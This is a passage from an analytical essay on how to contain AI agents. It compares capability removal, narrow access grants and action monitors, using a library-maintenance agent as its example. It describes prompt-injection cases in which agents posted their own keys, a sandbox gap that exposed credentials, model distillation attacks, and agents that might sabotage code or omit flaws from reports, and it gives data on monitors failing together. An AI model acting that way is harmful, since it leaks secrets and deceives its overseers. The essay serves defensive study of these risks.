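| A mistaken grant | Slight. It helps only if the misuse needs a removed ability. | Weak. The monitor enforces the mistake. | Slightly better. The extra access remains, but the agent has fewer specialised skills to use on it. |
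| A leak through a permitted public sink | None. Copying a secret into a comment takes no special skill. | Weak if the monitor ignores content. Human review closes most of the gap but takes time. | No better than external restriction alone. |
| A model misuses what it legitimately holds | Partial. Developers can remove specialised skills but not the ones the job needs. | Partial. The monitor confines the damage to what the grant allows but can't judge the model's purpose. | Better than either alone. Ordinary skills used within the grant remain a danger. |

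Classifiers like Anthropic's also work from outside the model, and they can block many harmful answers, though some will get through.

### Harmful answers and ordinary abilities

A monitor on actions can't stop harm done by an answer alone, because every chatbot needs permission to reply. External restrictions also work only on machines the operator controls. Even if the weights stay secure, a competitor can copy a model's ability by training another model on its answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based AI firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. If a model lacks an ability, its answers can't demonstrate it, but they may still help another model acquire it a little. In an experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, harmless answers improved another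 model's hazardous chemistry abilities.

Removing abilities from a model's weights doesn't protect against attacks that need only an ordinary ability. An email assistant has to be able to send email, so its developer must leave that ability in, and an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the assistant use it against its owner.

An assistant can also access data it doesn't need without an attacker's involvement. Siu and colleagues imagine their cooking assistant searching a user's medical records for dietary restrictions when asked to suggest recipes. It has permission to query the database and is still trying to suggest recipes, but the request didn't call for medical records. The developer can't prevent this by removing the assistant's ability to query databases, because it uses the same ability to check the pantry. The operator can prevent it by granting a token for the pantry but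 not for the records.

Some limits inside a model work only alongside limits outside it. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) extends the nested design of Rauba and colleagues to several parties with different levels of access. The gating would not survive a change to the weights, so those parties may only send queries, and ordinary access control has to keep them away from the weights.

### A misaligned model

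Labels that record where data came from can help catch an agent that obeys planted text, because an outsider's words led to the action. Siu and colleagues define agentic misalignment as an agent intentionally pursuing an objective it generated itself. This can happen without any untrusted document in the context, and then a rule against outside influence cannot detect it.

A narrow grant still limits the damage because the monitor checks the agent's actions, not its motives. If the library agent can write only to a private queue, it can't publish a release, whatever its goal. But it could leave a serious flaw out of its report or recommend a bad change without exceeding its permissions. Siu and colleagues likewise point out that sandboxes don't prevent violations committed through permitted actions.

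Removing abilities from a model's weights would help mainly by protecting the monitors and sandboxes that contain it. These are software, so a model that is good at exploiting software is more likely to find a way through them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes current models as increasingly capable of complex, multistep cyber operations, particularly without their safeguards. However, removing the skill doesn't remove the model's tendency toward misuse, which would still show in whatever it can do.

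Attempts to get around restrictions seem to be rare in Anthropic's models. Anthropic found them in fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored, and as with Mythos 5.1, the model was trying to finish the user's task. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

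### Thirty possible flows

Suppose the library agent's computer can reach six sources of data: bug reports, source code, test results, private notes on unfixed flaws, the maintainers' email and the signing keys. It can send data to five sinks: a private queue, public comments, the main copy of the code, the release server and the open web. Data from any source could end up in any sink, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 possible flows. Several would be disastrous, such as posting the signing keys in a public comment.

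The maintainers now give the agent a single job. It compares new bug reports with the private notes, tells the maintainers when a stranger has found a flaw they already know about, and thanks the stranger in public. The job needs two sources and two sinks, so a matching grant leaves 2 × 2 = 4 flows:

| | Private queue | Public comments |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | Needed for the job | Harmless if the reports are already public |
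| Private notes | Needed for the job | A leak |

The grant closed 26 flows, including every flow from the keys. But two of the remaining four are public, and one of those can publish the notes. A planted line in a bug report might trigger it, and Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that a monitor that ignores content can't reliably stop such a leak. The number of flows is therefore a better guide to how much the maintainers have to check than to how much danger is left.

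The maintainers could close the dangerous flow by splitting the job between two runs of the model. One run reads only the bug report and posts the thanks, while the other reads both the report and the notes but writes only to the queue. That leaves three flows, but the message of thanks has to be the same whether or not the flaw is in the notes, because "we already know about this" would reveal that it is. The maintainers also have to keep the two grants apart, since grants that are harmless separately can leak information when combined, as in the example from Spera.

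Removing abilities from the model's weights would leave all 30 flows open. The agent needs to be able to read files and write text, and those two abilities are enough to move a secret from one place to another.

Real agents have leaked secrets in a similar way. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan, working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, put an instruction in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's security-review agent then posted its own access key as a comment. The attacker needed no server to receive the key, because the agent was allowed to post comments.

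Microsoft (2026) found another gap in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs an agent on a project's bug reports and proposed changes. Commands ran in a sandbox with the credentials removed, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach them. Anthropic blocked this route within a week of Microsoft's report. In the library example, a similar mistake would add the signing keys as a third source, increasing the four flows to six with no change to the written grant. Microsoft advises projects to follow Meta's Rule of Two, use a separate key for each workflow and environment, and give each key only the permissions it needs.

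### Removing the ability to build exploits

If the agent's model could not build exploits, a contributor who asked for one would get nothing useful. A planted request for an exploit would also fail, as would an attempt to use the agent to break into a test server it can reach. Someone who stole the weights would have to restore the ability first.

The private notes would be as exposed as before. An outsider who obtained them could give them to another model and ask it for the exploit. The agent could still sabotage the library, because inserting a subtle flaw mostly takes ordinary programming skill.

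Removal partly duplicates protection that the grant already provides. If everything the agent writes about flaws goes to the private queue, an exploit it wrote for a stranger would reach the maintainers instead. Removal adds more protection against a contributor who can read the queue, and the most against someone who steals the weights. Even that protection weakens as other models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, after which a thief could download a model with a similar ability.

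Nobody has measured how many more flaws the agent would miss if its ability to build exploits were removed. Suppose it finds 100 flaws a year, and the removal makes it miss one in ten. Ten flaws a year would then stay in a library that many other programs use, where attackers might find them. An exploit can also show that a suspected flaw is real, so without one, the maintainers would have to check more false alarms by hand. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted cyber defenders cover verifying vulnerabilities as well as finding them.

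Opus 5's uneven results show that the two skills can develop at different rates, which gives some reason to hope that removing one might do little damage to the other. But they don't show that a developer can remove one from a model that already has both.

For these maintainers, then, I would expect the narrow grant to matter more than the removal.

They trust most of the people who can read the queue, and they don't hold the weights. A developer about to publish a model's weights has the opposite priorities, because no grant will apply to the copies other people run.

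### The case for using both

The simplest argument for combining the approaches is that they fail in different places. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes safeguards at different stages of an agent's work as complementary layers. For example, checks on an agent's actions can't fully undo the effects of poisoned data the agent has already taken in.

Each approach can also make the other work better. Limiting the sources an agent can access helps keep it from regaining knowledge that was filtered out, and a model that lacks the skills to build exploits is less likely to escape its sandbox.

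*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a probabilistic argument for using several safeguards. If safety depends on one safeguard that fails 1% of the time, the system fails 1% of the time. If disaster requires five such safeguards to fail at once, its probability is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. This figure holds only if the failures are independent.

### Cost and lost usefulness

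Filtering takes little compute compared with the training that follows it. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours. But the library's maintainers can't train a model on the filtered data, so they can only choose among models that others have trained.

A monitor needs almost no computing time to run. DelegateGuard's authorisation check takes one or two microseconds. Most of the effort comes from people, who have to write the grants, update them when the work changes and deal with requests that the monitor wrongly refuses.

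Lost usefulness is a more serious objection. Siu and colleagues cite a detector for planted instructions that reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo by 86% but cut completion of ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. Losses from separate layers compound. If scoping kept an agent from doing 5% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and a monitor then blocked 10% of the rest, the agent would complete 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the original tasks.

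Better engineering can reduce these losses. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in resistance to attack. An operator can also reserve the strictest limits for the few jobs that handle secrets or write to public destinations.

### False assurance

A safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. Maintainers who believe that their agent can't build exploits may let it reach more machines. If the ability was only suppressed rather than removed, that wider access increases the damage the agent could do if the ability returns.

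*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes three depths of removal: the model stops giving the unwanted output, its internal traces of the knowledge become weaker, or it becomes equivalent to a model that never saw the material. The first is enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text to ordinary users. Removing hazardous knowledge or hidden triggers requires the third, which none of the surveyed methods reliably achieves. Most published tests assume an attacker who can only send queries, so a good score reveals little about what someone with the weights could recover.

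Operators can also misjudge whether a monitor is working. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested ten mistakes in setting up DelegateGuard's grants and labels, and only two let attacks through. Both included the unnecessary "convenience" sink and did not disrupt ordinary work.

### Safeguards that fail together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether safeguards for agents fail independently. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which needed to be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

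| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

The effective number of independent safeguards is n = ln P / ln g, where P is the share of dangerous actions that every safeguard missed and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added much less protection than an independent safeguard would have. For the rules and one judge, n is about 2.

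A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught a few that the judges had missed.

These results don't cover attackers who adapt to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of actions from a field they didn't target. Several conclusions depended on whether sending an action to a human counted as stopping it. Counting it that way is fair only if the human examines the action carefully. Yang couldn't determine how much the judges failed on the same cases because they reasoned alike and how much because the cases were hard.

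Other evidence suggests that AI systems often share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions shared substantial failures. The instruction that made Anthropic's review agent post its key also worked on agents from Google and GitHub, so running a second company's agent as a check might not have helped. In Microsoft's test, one planted instruction got past both the model's refusal and a scanner that looks for leaked keys.

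Yang's rules and judges all examined proposed actions, so the results don't show how often weight-level scoping and a monitor would fail together. There is some reason to expect their failures to be fairly independent, because a monitor that compares a web address with a list works the same way whatever the model learned in training, and filtering the training data doesn't depend on how the maintainers wrote their grant.

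The people who set up the two safeguards could still overlook the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list the terms for their filter, and Progent uses one to write an agent's permissions. If the same model did both jobs and missed a danger, the agent would keep both the dangerous ability and the permission to use it. Testing each safeguard against its own list would not reveal the omission, so the operator would need to test the complete system with attacks designed by someone who had seen neither list.
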